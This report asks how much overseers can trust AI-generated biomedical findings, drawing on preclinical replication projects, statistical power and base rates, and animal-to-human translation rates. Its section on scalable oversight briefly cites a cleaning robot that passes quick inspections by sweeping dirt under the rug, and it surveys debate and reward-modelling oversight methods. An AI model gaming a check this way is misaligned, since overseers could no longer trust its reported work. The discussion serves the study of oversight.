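# How much should overseers trust AI-generated biomedical findings, given how often preclinical results replicate?

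## What is an overseer asked to trust when an AI reports a biomedical finding?

Preclinical research is the experimental work on cells, tissues and animals that scientists do before they try a treatment in people. AI systems now search the literature for this work, suggest which drug might act on which disease, and analyse laboratory measurements. In this report, an overseer is anyone who decides what to do with the results, whether a scientist choosing the next experiment, a funder, a drug company, a regulator or the developer of the AI. This decision would be hard even without AI, because many preclinical results published by human scientists fail when other laboratories repeat the work, and few ever become treatments.

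Suppose an AI system searches the literature on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells, and proposes that an existing drug for high blood pressure would also work against the leukaemia. This is an AI-proposed hypothesis, meaning a testable claim that nobody has tested yet. A laboratory then grows twelve cultures of leukaemia cells and adds the drug to six of them. Three days later, the treated cultures contain on average 40% fewer living cells than the untreated ones. The AI system analyses the counts and reports that the drug kills leukaemia cells. That report is an AI-generated finding, meaning a claim that an AI system presents as based on data, regardless of who ran the experiment.

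### Six claims inside one finding

"The drug works against leukaemia" can mean at least six things, and an overseer may have good reason to accept one but not another.

1. The idea is worth testing. A plausible mechanism is enough here, because a mistake costs one cell experiment.
2. The data analysis is correct. Someone has to re-run it on the original counts. A typical error would be to treat three readings from one culture as three separate cultures, which makes the result look more certain than it is.
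3. The drug kills these cells. Correct arithmetic cannot settle this. If the laboratory dissolved the drug in alcohol and gave the untreated cultures plain water, the alcohol may have done the killing.
4. Another laboratory would see the same. This takes a second team with its own cells and its own batch of the drug.
5. The drug works in animals, usually mice that carry human leukaemia cells. It has to reach the cancer at a dose the animal survives.
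6. The drug helps patients. Only clinical trials, which test treatments in people, can show whether they live longer or better and what side effects they pay for it.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. An approved drug already has safety data, but only for its usual dose, and the concentration that kills cells in a dish may be far higher than is safe in a patient's blood.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) sets out a similar ladder of seven levels. The lowest level is a claim that an AI has proposed a possible mechanism, which requires only consistency with the literature. Higher levels include a controlled experiment, independent replication and proof of a causal mechanism. The highest is a claim about practical use, which requires evidence of safety and efficacy. Li judges that much of the evidence from AI science systems reaches no higher than computational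 support, a single experiment or independent replication, while public descriptions tend towards claims about mechanisms and treatments. In one of Li's examples, which also concerns leukaemia, the published evidence on Google's Co-Scientist supports the claim that some of the drugs it proposed acted against particular leukaemia cell lines in the laboratory, but not the claim that it discovered new leukaemia treatments.

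Li describes a claim that goes beyond its evidence as being in debt. Whoever makes the claim can clear the debt by collecting more evidence or by weakening the claim, which takes no new experiments. For example, "kills leukaemia cells" becomes "reduced living cells by 40% in one cell line, at one dose, over three days". Li's ladder is also meant for mathematics and materials science, and has no separate rung for animal experiments. A biomedical overseer needs one, since a result in a dish and a result in a mouse are very different grounds for starting a trial.

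### How to read the experiment

The 40% drop is the effect size, which measures how large a difference is. Statistical significance is separate. Suppose the analysis gives a p-value of 0.03. This means that if the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 3 experiments out of 100. Biologists usually count a p-value below 5% as significant. This significance threshold is also the false-positive rate, because about one in twenty experiments on useless drugs will show a "significant" difference anyway. With enough cultures, even a 2% drop in living cells would pass the threshold, although the effect would be too small to interest doctors.

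Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With six cultures per group and the scatter between cultures implied by a p-value of 0.03, the invented experiment would detect a true 40% drop only about 60% of the time, and a true 20% drop about 20% of the time. Nine cultures per group would raise the power to detect a 40% drop to roughly 80%. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) set 80% as their minimum when they planned to repeat published cancer experiments, as reported in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

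The base rate is the share of untested hypotheses of a given kind that are true. If an AI system proposes 100 approved drugs as leukaemia treatments and ten of them kill leukaemia cells, the base rate is 10%. Nobody can look this number up, but it strongly affects how far a positive result can be trusted, because each of the 90 useless drugs has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a significant result. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical cancer research to a vast "diagnostic machine" that picks out hypotheses to send on towards clinical trials. A positive screening test for a rare disease is often a false alarm even when the test is good, and a positive cell experiment has the same weakness when few hypotheses of its kind are true.

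Reproducing a finding means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the same answer. Replicating it means repeating the experiment to see whether new data support the claim. Errington, Denis and colleagues add an intermediate check, robustness, which is whether the finding holds up under other reasonable analyses of the original data. For the leukaemia drug, someone could reproduce the finding by running the AI system's code on the twelve cell counts again, perhaps in an afternoon, but would have to grow new cells to replicate it.

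Replication is the stronger check, but it has limits. Errington, Mathur and colleagues point out in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that a finding can be replicable but invalid, because the original experiment and every repeat may share a design flaw. If a second laboratory copied the first one's protocol, including the alcohol, it would see the same dead cells. It is also not always clear what counts as a successful replication. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, ask what it means to repeat a method and which results qualify as "the same". Suppose the second laboratory finds 15% fewer living cells, with a p-value of 0.3. The replication failed by the significance threshold, but an experiment of this size would usually miss a real 15% effect. A more careful reading is that the drug may have an effect, probably a smaller one than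 the first experiment suggested.

Translation means turning a laboratory result into a treatment that works in patients. It can fail even if every replication succeeds, for instance because the liver breaks the drug down before it reaches the bone marrow, where the leukaemia grows.

### What AI science systems do, and who does the experiments

An AI science system is software that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next step within that stage. Current systems are usually built on a large language model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and excludes cases where a person prompts every step.

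*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Co-Scientist system proposes hypotheses. A scientist types in a research goal, and the system divides the work among several "agents", copies of a language model with different instructions. One searches the literature and writes hypotheses. Another reviews them for plausibility and novelty. A third runs a tournament of simulated debates between hypotheses and scores them on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A fourth rewrites and combines the top-rated hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. The scientist can step in at any point, and receives ranked hypotheses with suggested experimental protocols. An overseer should know that a high Elo score means a hypothesis won debates judged by a language model, and that the score includes no laboratory measurements.

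Other systems also analyse the data. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report that Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, generated all the hypotheses, chose all the experiments and analysed all the data in its first project, while human researchers carried out the physical experiments. This is the usual division of labour in biomedicine. The researchers who ran the experiments can therefore vouch for the cells and the pipetting, but may never have checked the analysis.

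Robotic laboratories are exceptions because they run experiments themselves. Ding and colleagues trace them to a "Robot Scientist" that tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes two decades ago. Humans still need to check their work. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory whose 2023 paper announced dozens of new materials. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

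Developers leave the decision to the user. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that can explore thousands of research directions, and notes that users are responsible for any decisions they make using its outputs.

### Why biology is hard for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) starts with the shortage of time for checking. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner could judge its work properly by inspecting the office for a few hours, but doesn't have time to do so after every training run. The robot must therefore learn mostly from quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which it can pass by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper suggests combining a few thorough inspections with many quick checks,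 and learning when a quick check can stand in for a thorough inspection. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) starts with difficulty, and defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

Of the two problems, volume may arise first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before its content exceeds expert understanding. They are writing about AI-written code and AI research, but the point applies readily to biomedical findings. A haematologist can follow the argument for the blood-pressure drug, but would struggle to review four hundred such arguments, all fluent and all with citations.

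In biology, checking a hypothesis thoroughly requires an experiment. A quicker but less thorough check is to ask people or AI systems whether it sounds right. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast this with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, often as soon as it appears. In those fields, an AI system can generate vast numbers of candidates and discard the wrong ones. Each biomedical test, however, is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

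How long testing takes depends on the claim. FutureHouse took two and a half months from first conceiving Robin to submitting a paper, including the cell experiments. A mouse study of the leukaemia drug would take months, and trials in patients would take years. Independent replication can also be slow. Errington, Denis and colleagues set out to repeat 193 cancer experiments and completed 50 between 2013 and 2020. The result of a test may also be wrong. The twelve-culture experiment would miss a real 40% effect four times in ten.

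This weakens existing oversight methods. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, covers three. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI evaluators to help them judge other AI systems. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. According to the survey, the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where someone can often verify a step on the spot. Verifying a biomedical step, such as "This drug should block the pathway that keeps leukaemia cells alive", may require a laboratory.

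Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which people without specialist knowledge questioned an unreliable AI assistant and then gave their own answers. On exam questions and timed reading comprehension, the participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This is encouraging for difficult questions whose answers are already known. The researchers could score the participants because both tests had answer keys. There is no answer key for a new claim about leukaemia, and even the best haematologist would have to wait for the results of cell experiments.

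### A short record to reason from

Ideally, an overseer would look up the hit rate for earlier AI-proposed hypotheses of the same kind, meaning the share of tested hypotheses that gave the hoped-for laboratory result. But the record is short and selective. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, yet Zitnik and colleagues describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as still often anecdotal. Li notes that the published case reports on general-purpose models such as GPT-5 are curated examples, and nobody can compute a hit rate from successes alone. Hardly any of this evidence comes from patients. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on Co-Scientist and Robin, relays the developers' caution that the leukaemia results come from cell lines and still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

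The record of human findings is much longer. It includes large replication projects, such as one in cancer biology where Errington, Mathur and colleagues found that fewer than half of the positive effects held up. Much of that record applies directly to AI-generated findings. An experiment on six cultures has the same significance threshold and statistical power whether a professor or a language model suggested the drug. Faulty controls and mislabelled cells don't depend on the source of the idea either.

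The base rate does depend on whether an AI system or a scientist proposed the hypothesis. An AI system might propose true hypotheses more often because it reads more widely than any scientist, or less often because it learned from a literature full of results that do not replicate. The number of attempts behind each reported success and the reliability of the analysis may also differ. An overseer can start from the figures for human research and adjust them for these differences, some of which are easy to ask about. In the leukaemia case, an overseer would first ask how many other drugs the AI system proposed, and how many of them the laboratory tried before this one came out positive.

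## How often do preclinical results replicate?

The best-documented evidence comes from cancer research. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology team repeated experiments from some of the most widely read cancer papers of 2010 to 2012. Of the positive effects they could test statistically, meaning claims that a drug or gene did something, 43% were significant in the same direction, and almost all were smaller than originally reported. A Brazilian project that repeated experiments drawn at random from the country's biomedical papers found even lower rates. These percentages vary considerably with the definition of success. They also cover only the experiments the teams finished, about a quarter of those planned in the cancer project.

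### From 193 planned experiments to 50

Errington and colleagues ranked cancer biology papers by citations and readership and took the top ones from each year, leaving out those that reported only genomic, protein or high-throughput data. This gave them 53 papers, 50 of them from the Nature, Cell and Science families of journals. From these they picked 193 experiments, favouring those that supported a paper's main conclusions.

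The team submitted each plan to the journal eLife as a Registered Report. In this format, reviewers judge the design before anyone does the experiment, and the journal commits to publishing the results, whatever they are. eLife always invited authors from the original paper to join the review. The format removes most of the temptation to withhold a disappointing result. However, eLife did reject one of the 18 finished reports, which the team then posted as a preprint.

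Most of the 193 experiments never got that far, and the most common obstacle was finding out what the original scientists had done. No paper described an experiment completely enough for the team to write a protocol from it. Some gaps were small, such as a missing catalogue number, but the worst included how many cells the scientists had injected into each mouse or on which day they took the measurements. The team sent questions to the original authors. For 26% of the experiments the authors were extremely helpful, in one case sending raw data, mouse strain numbers and an extra assay that the journal hadn't had room for. For 32% they gave no help or never replied. One author answered a request for details by saying that "a standard procedure was used", and some questioned whether replication was worth doing at all.

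Data were just as scarce. To decide how many animals or cultures a replication needs, a team has to know how large the original effect was and how much the measurements varied. For 68% of the experiments, the team could not get the original data from the paper or its authors, so it had to estimate averages and variation from the heights of bars and error bars in the printed graphs. About a quarter of the experiments came with only a representative image or graph, so the team had to guess these values.

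Obtaining materials caused further delays. For 136 experiments, the team needed a cell line, antibody, mouse strain or piece of DNA that no company or repository supplied. The original authors offered to share at least some of the materials for 94 of these experiments, but an offer didn't guarantee delivery. In one case, the two institutions spent more than a year on the legal agreement for a DNA construct without finishing it, so the team made its own copy.

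The journal accepted plans for 87 experiments, and laboratories started 76. Two-thirds of those needed changes to a protocol that experts had already approved, because cells or animals did not behave as the original paper had described. One experiment on brain tumours required at least 80% of the cancer cells to carry an added gene. The laboratory tried new cells, new DNA and the original researchers' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped when costs kept rising. It never tested the original claim, so the experiment counts as neither a successful nor a failed replication. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, at about $53,000 per experiment. Replicating a paper took nearly four years on average, from selection to publication.

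The 143 missing experiments make the replication rate very uncertain. About half of the 50 completed experiments replicated, if success means a significant result in the same direction. The rate for the whole list would therefore be 13% if every missing experiment had failed and 87% if every one had succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but the gap between them is far wider than any margin of error in the published percentages.

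It is hard to know how the missing experiments bias the result. Laboratories that keep good records and answer letters may also do more careful experiments, in which case the completed sample overstates how often preclinical results replicate. But Errington and colleagues acknowledge that they may have accidentally chosen the weaker experiments within each paper, which would have the opposite effect. They checked whether replications succeeded more often when the original authors had shared materials or given good answers, and found no consistent link. This is mildly reassuring, but the check could include only completed experiments.

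An AI system that designs an experiment from published papers works from the same incomplete descriptions as the replication team did, but it cannot ask the original researchers for the missing details. It has to guess them, and readers may not be able to tell which details of a fluent protocol are guesses.

### Seven ways to count a success

One experiment can yield several effects, for instance when a drug changes both the size of a tumour and how long the mouse lives. The 50 experiments gave 158 effects, of which 136 were positive and 22 were null, meaning the original authors had concluded that there was little or no effect. Errington and colleagues compared the originals and replications in seven ways.

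The most lenient criterion is whether the replication found an effect in the same direction as the original, whatever its size. If the original drug shrank tumours, for example, any shrinkage in the replication counts as a success. 79% of positive effects met this criterion, but half would be expected to meet it by chance alone.

The rate falls sharply when replications must also be statistically significant. Of 97 positive effects with suitable numbers, 42 (43%) were significant in the same direction, 48 showed no significant effect, and 7 were significant in the opposite direction. If the original results had been accurate, about 87% should have succeeded, because the team planned most experiments with enough animals or cultures to detect an effect of the published size. The project's margin of error for the 43% runs from 25% to 62%, which is well below 87%.

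Many of the failed replications could have been testing real effects that the original papers exaggerated. A replication with an 87% chance of detecting an effect of the published size has only about a one-in-three chance if the true effect is half as large. If exaggeration explained many of the failures, their p-values should cluster towards the low end, with many near misses. Errington and colleagues found them spread roughly evenly, as they would be if there were no effects to find. This is evidence against exaggeration as the main explanation, though weak because there were so few results.

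Three further criteria use ranges around the estimates. A 95% confidence interval is, loosely, the range of effect sizes that fits the data from one experiment. Only 18% of the original effect sizes fell inside the replication's interval, while 43% of the replication effect sizes fell inside the original's. The percentages differ because the original experiments were smaller, with a median sample of 8 compared with 12 in the replications, and small experiments have wide intervals. A prediction interval is wider still because it also allows for chance variation in the new experiment, and 58% of the replications met this criterion. However, the less precise the original result is, the harder it is for a replication to fail this test.

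The sixth method pools the data from the original and the replication and tests them together. It gives a replication rate of 62%, higher than every other method except checking whether the two effects point in the same direction. But pooling assumes that both experiments are equally unbiased. The replications had no publication bias because the team reported every outcome, whereas the originals came from a literature that favours positive results.

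The project also compared effect sizes, expressed as standardised mean differences (the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical scatter within a group). The median positive effect was 2.96 in the original papers and 0.43 in the replications, which is 85% smaller. If the original effect sizes had been accurate, about half of the replications should have found larger effects, but only 3 of 97 did. Replication results were better in psychology, which is often treated as the home of the replication crisis. Across 307 psychology replications, effects averaged 68% of their original size, and 64% were significant in the same direction as the original.

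If the leukaemia drug's effect in the earlier example shrank by 85%, the 40% drop in living cells would become a 6% drop. With the same scatter between cultures, a laboratory would need more than 300 cultures per group, instead of the original experiment's six, to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller drop.

To get one overall figure, Errington and colleagues combined the five criteria that also work for null effects: significance, the two confidence intervals, the prediction interval and the pooled test. They counted a replication as successful if it passed at least three. By this rule, 40% of positive effects and 80% of null effects replicated, or 46% of all effects. Only 13 of the 97 positive effects passed all five criteria, and 21 passed none.

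The 80% replication rate for null effects rests on just 15 cases, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect twice. When the team pooled the original and replication data, a third of the null effects became statistically significant. An overseer has the same reason for caution when an AI system reports that a compound showed no toxicity in a handful of mice.

Animal experiments replicated much less often than experiments in cells and other non-animal systems. Only 12% of positive animal effects were significant in the same direction when repeated, compared with 54% of positive effects from other experiments. But effects shrank by similar proportions in both groups, 84% in animals and 78% elsewhere. The original animal effects were smaller, so they were harder to detect after shrinking. The size of the original effect is a better predictor of replication than whether the experiment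 used animals. The quality of the original animal work also can't be ruled out as a factor. Of the 15 original animal experiments, none reported that the scientists were blind to which animals had received the treatment, and only one reported assigning animals at random.

### A random sample from Brazil

The cancer project covered famous papers in one field, whereas the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of laboratories whose revised results appeared in 2026, took a random sample of ordinary ones. Its coordinators searched papers published by Brazilian institutions between 1998 and 2017 for experiments that used one of three common methods: the MTT assay, which estimates how many cells are alive from a colour change; RT-PCR, which measures the activity of a gene; and the elevated plus maze, which measures anxiety in rats and mice. The leukaemia laboratory might well have used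 a test like the MTT assay. From each paper, the team took the first statistically significant comparison that met its conditions, provided that the materials could be bought and the expected cost was no more than about $1,300.

The project planned to repeat 20 experiments with each of three methods, each in three laboratories, for a total of 180 replications. The coordinators explain in an eLife interview, *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, that the laboratories did not know the original results or who had obtained them. Each laboratory filled the gaps in the published method itself, so the three protocols for an experiment could differ slightly. The coordinators asked the original authors for missing information but kept it out of the protocols, because they wanted to know how often a laboratory could repeat a finding from the published paper alone, which is all most readers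 have. The project cost about $208,000, roughly as much as four experiments in the cancer project, although the participating laboratories supplied their own staff and equipment.

Laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 replications. A committee then checked how each had gone, without seeing the results, and excluded 53. The reasons it gave were:

- departures from the protocol (18)
- a wrong choice of what counts as an independent sample (12)
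- too small a sample (9)
- poor documentation (6)
- uninterpretable results (2)
- some combination of these (6)

One way to choose the wrong sample is to count repeated readings from one culture as separate cultures, as in the earlier leukaemia example. The excluded replications made up more than a third of the data, but they had succeeded about as often as the others, and putting them back changes the rates very little.

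That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments. The coordinators had set five criteria in advance:

- The original effect fell within the prediction interval of the replications in 44% of experiments. This required at least two replications, so it covers 39 experiments.
- At least half of the laboratories judged that they had replicated the result in 42%.
- The combined replication effect fell within the original's confidence interval in 29%.
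- At least half of the individual replications were significant in the same direction in 22%.
- The combined replications were significant in the same direction in 20%.

The laboratories' own judgments were generous, as many counted an effect in the right direction as a success regardless of the statistics. The coordinators also recalculated the replication rate under every combination of criteria, exclusions and statistical methods they considered reasonable. The rates ranged from 0% to 78%, with a median of 25% and the middle half between 19% and 33%. Effects shrank here too, with the median difference between treated and untreated groups falling from 80% in the original papers to 8% in the replications.

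The main weakness is low statistical power. The laboratories had planned for a 95% chance of detecting the original effect, but their measurements varied much more than the published ones, especially in the gene-activity experiments. Noisy replications more often miss real effects, which lowers the significance rates, and they produce wide prediction intervals, which raises the 44% figure. Among the 35 experiments with adequate power, 26% were significant in the same direction and 38% passed the prediction-interval test. Low power therefore explains some of the gap between the criteria, but most of the adequately powered replications still failed each test.

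The scatter may have arisen because the replicating laboratories were less skilled. But published measurements can also appear less variable than they were, because authors drop outlying values, mislabel their error bars or count samples that are not independent. After posting a first version of the results, the project's coordinators found errors in the compiled data of 26 replications and rechecked every data sheet by hand. Those corrections are why the 2026 figures differ slightly from the ones in earlier coverage.

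### Company reports and a newer project on fruit flies

Concern about preclinical research was widespread before either project reported, largely because of findings from two drug companies. Scientists at Bayer compared published claims with the company's own data in 67 projects, 47 of them on cancer, and found complete agreement in only 20–25%. Scientists at Amgen tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" papers on cancer and blood diseases and succeeded with 6, or 11%. They had chosen papers that described something completely new, and expected some to fail.

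People still quote these figures widely, but nobody outside the companies can examine them. Errington and colleagues point out that, because of commercial secrecy, the reports gave very little information about which studies had failed or how the companies had repeated them. Readers can't tell whether "confirmed" meant a significant result, a similar effect size or a drug project worth continuing. The Bayer figure came from a questionnaire to 23 laboratory heads about work done for commercial purposes. Both reports are best read as an early warning that later, more open work has largely supported.

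Smaller academic efforts had similar results. Of 12 replications in spinal cord injury research, two clearly reproduced the original finding, but one did so only under narrow conditions and the other showed a much weaker effect. The ALS Therapy Development Institute, which works on a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model where earlier research had reported benefits, and found no benefit from any of them.

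*A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* (2026), which seems at first to contradict these findings, covers research on the immune system of fruit flies published between 1959 and 2011. Specialists extracted the claims from each paper and searched the rest of the literature for evidence on them. They judged that other publications had verified 61% of the claims, partly verified 7.5% and challenged only 6.8%. Nobody had followed up the remaining quarter or so. When the team tested some of those in the laboratory, 16% held up.

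The 61% and the 16% measure different things. The fruit-fly team picked claims that looked suspicious or were easy to test, so 16% is probably too low for neglected claims in general. The 61% may be too high. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that scientists tend to find what earlier papers led them to expect, or that journals prefer results that agree with the existing literature. The team replied that most verified claims are solid and put the share of irreproducible claims at 10–20%, but it added confirmation bias to its list of possible explanations. Only a new test of randomly chosen claims could settle the matter.

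When an AI system supports a claim by citing five papers that agree with it, it gives an overseer the kind of evidence behind the 61%. That evidence has some value, particularly where many laboratories use a result every week and would notice if it were wrong, but it is not equivalent to a new experiment by people who don't know which result is expected.

### What a failed replication means

Scientists have disputed these numbers on several grounds. One is that the replicators lacked the original team's skill, since laboratory work depends on habits that nobody writes down, but this is not very convincing for the cancer project. Its experiments took place in laboratories with relevant expertise, using original materials where possible and protocols that specialists had approved. Success did not depend consistently on whether a commercial laboratory or a university facility did the work. Prescrire,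 a French drug bulletin, notes that the Amgen scientists often contacted the original authors, used their reagents and sometimes worked in their laboratories. Critics had made the same complaint in psychology, but when a later project had experts improve the disputed protocols and reran the studies, the success rate did not rise.

The objection is stronger for the Brazilian replications. Almost all of them departed from their protocols in some way, and more experienced teams found slightly stronger evidence for the original effects, although this could be chance because the coordinators tested many such links. However, the replicating laboratories were much like the ones that had produced the original papers. If ordinary laboratories lack the skill to repeat these experiments, they may not have done them reliably the first time either.

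Biological variation may also explain some failed replications. Cells change as they grow, and mice respond to their food, their cage and whoever handles them, so an original result and a conflicting replication could both be correct for the conditions in which each team worked. The Brazilian data support this to some extent, because laboratories that didn't know what result to expect still disagreed considerably. But the replications typically differed from the original about a fifth more than they differed from each other. Variation between laboratories can't easily explain that extra difference, but selective publication of striking results can.

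When Errington and colleagues tried to allow for real differences between laboratories, the expected success rate fell only from 87% to 85%. I would not treat this as a full answer, because they had to estimate the variation from earlier multi-site replications, and cancer cells may vary more than that.

Even if a replication failed only because its materials differed from the original study's, that should give an overseer little reassurance about the original result. A drug that kills leukaemia cells only in one supplier's growth medium is unlikely to work across patients, who differ far more than batches of medium do.

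People also tend to decide that experimental conditions matter after they have seen the result. One replication tested whether cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, are unusually sensitive to a class of drugs called PARP inhibitors. The team couldn't get all of the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. According to Errington and colleagues, the reviewers of the plan raised no concern about this. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cells explained the failure, and they criticised the timing of one experiment although it was identical to the original. They wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive", and the team refused. The reviewers may have been right about the cells, but their explanation was a new hypothesis that someone would have to test before using it to defend the original finding.

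Criticism of how the papers were chosen is more reasonable. Highly cited papers may report more surprising claims, which are more often wrong, so the cancer project could make the wider literature look worse than it is. Or prestigious journals may check their papers more strictly, in which case the wider literature is even worse than the project suggests. The Brazilian sample came mostly from less prominent journals and still had lower replication rates than the cancer project on comparable criteria. The two projects differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but the Brazilian result makes it hard to blame the low rates on famous papers alone.

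One failed replication does not refute a finding. Errington and colleagues write that after dozens of replications they have "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings". The original may have been a false alarm, the replication may have missed a real effect, or an unnoticed difference between the experiments may matter. After a single failure, an overseer should lower their confidence and check the replication's statistical power. The overall rates are still informative, because errors by the replicators would have to be very common to explain a drop from 87% to 43%.

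A low replication rate doesn't prove that the research system works badly. Kane and Kimmelman object that replication rates don't measure how often preclinical research wrongly discards real effects, or how much each kind of mistake harms society. Many false leads are tolerable if researchers check them before acting on them. Replication rates also differ from the share of findings that are true, which depends on the base rate and statistical power as well.

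### The range an overseer can defend

| Project | What the team examined | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | 67 company projects, mostly on cancer | Published data fully in line with company data | 20–25% |
| Amgen | 53 "landmark" papers on cancer and blood diseases | Company scientists confirmed the finding | 11% |
| Spinal cord injury replications | 12 replications | Finding clearly replicated | 2 of 12 |
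| Cancer project, positive effects | 136 effects | Same direction | 79% |
| | 97 effects with suitable numbers | Significant, same direction | 43% |
| | The same 97 effects | At least three of five criteria | 40% |
| Cancer project, null effects | 15 effects | At least three of five criteria | 80% |
| Brazilian project | 45 experiments | Combined result significant, same direction | 20% |
| | 39 experiments with several replications | Original within prediction interval | 44% |
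| | All combinations of criteria and analyses | Various | Median 25% |
| Fruit-fly immunity | Claims from 400 papers | Verified by other publications | 61% |
| | Selected claims without follow-up | Held up in new experiments | 16% |

If an overseer knows little else about a positive preclinical finding, a reasonable estimate is that a competent second laboratory would have a 20–45% chance of finding a significant effect in the same direction. The upper end comes from the cancer project. The lower end comes from the Brazilian project and is probably somewhat too low because of weak statistical power. The figures are higher if replication requires only agreement in direction or support from the existing literature, but those are easier tests.

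The estimate should rise with the size of the effect. It should be above 45% for a very large effect in cells, and perhaps below 20% for a modest effect in a few mice. The invented leukaemia result has a standardised difference of about 1.5. Although it comes from cells, that is close to the median of 1.61 for the original animal experiments and far below the median of 3.65 for the original non-animal experiments, so its estimate should be towards the bottom of the range. If the effect does reappear, the overseer should expect the drop in living cells to be much smaller than 40%.

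## How often do laboratory results hold in patients?

Even if three more laboratories repeated the leukaemia experiment and the drug killed the cells every time, it would probably still fail as a treatment. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, traced hundreds of treatments tested in animals. About half went on to some kind of study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% won approval. Cancer drugs that reach a first trial in people also have about a 5% chance of approval. Companies that use AI to discover drugs have done better than others in the first trials, which mainly test safety, but no better in the trials that first test whether a drug works.

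### Why a repeatable result can fail in people

The laboratory model may differ too much from the disease. Leukaemia cells in a dish have no liver, immune system or bone marrow around them. Animals are a closer match, but Ineichen and colleagues note that scientists often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, whereas the typical patient is elderly and has several other illnesses. In research on cardiac arrest, animals typically received the drug about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, compared with about 19.4 minutes for people.

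Sometimes patients cannot take the dose a drug needs to work, because they would not absorb that much or would not survive it. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026) mentions paeoniflorin, a plant compound that worked against diabetic nerve damage in animals but stalled in people, partly because it was difficult to get enough of it into the body.

The effect may also be real but too small to help patients. In tests of a cancer treatment that uses a virus to infect and kill tumour cells, 80–100% of tumours regressed in animals but only 0–24% in humans. Across 37 stroke treatments, the benefit shrank between animal studies and early trials, and again between early trials and large ones. The reviewers partly blamed a lack of randomisation and blinding in the animal studies, which was also common in the original papers of the cancer replication project. Some of the apparent gap between animals and people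 therefore comes from exaggerated animal results.

Finally, the drug may harm people in ways that animals cannot reveal. Natalizumab worked against multiple sclerosis in both animals and patients, but it had a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which animal tests detected 48% of the toxic effects that later appeared in people. When the animal tests found no toxicity, people had none 86% of the time. These figures leave out drugs that companies dropped after animal tests, some of which may have been safe for people. Lluís Montoliu, a researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, gives the example of chocolate, which people tolerate but which can kill a dog.

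Drugs fail most often because they don't work well enough. In one analysis of late-stage trials cited by Filipova and colleagues, this explained 57% of failures, while safety problems explained 17% and commercial reasons 22%. Scientists disagree about the underlying cause. In a letter, Groenen blamed animal models less than poor decisions, such as choosing a biological target that matters little in the human disease. AstraZeneca raised its success rate from 4% to 19% after changing how it chose targets, doses and patients. Filipova and colleagues replied that the company also made more use of human tissue models, so the improvement doesn't settle the dispute. It does suggest that better early choices can considerably improve a drug's chances.

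### What the 5% counts

Ineichen and colleagues started from systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question, rather than following treatments forward from the laboratory. They selected 122 reviews that had asked whether treatments carried over from animals to people, covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. For each treatment, they looked up the first published animal study, the first study in people and the first randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. They then checked whether the US regulator had approved the treatment, or whether British or Swiss medical guidelines recommended it.

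The main percentages cover the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old, because newer ones had had little time to succeed. The results for some disease areas were very different:

| Disease area | Treatments | Any study in people | Randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
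| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Treatments for the heart and circulation make up more than half of the sample and almost never won approval. For all the other diseases together, the approval rate was roughly 10%. The 20% rate for cancer comes from 3 approvals among 15 treatments, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 48%. That range is too wide for an overseer to use 20% as the base rate for a new cancer treatment.

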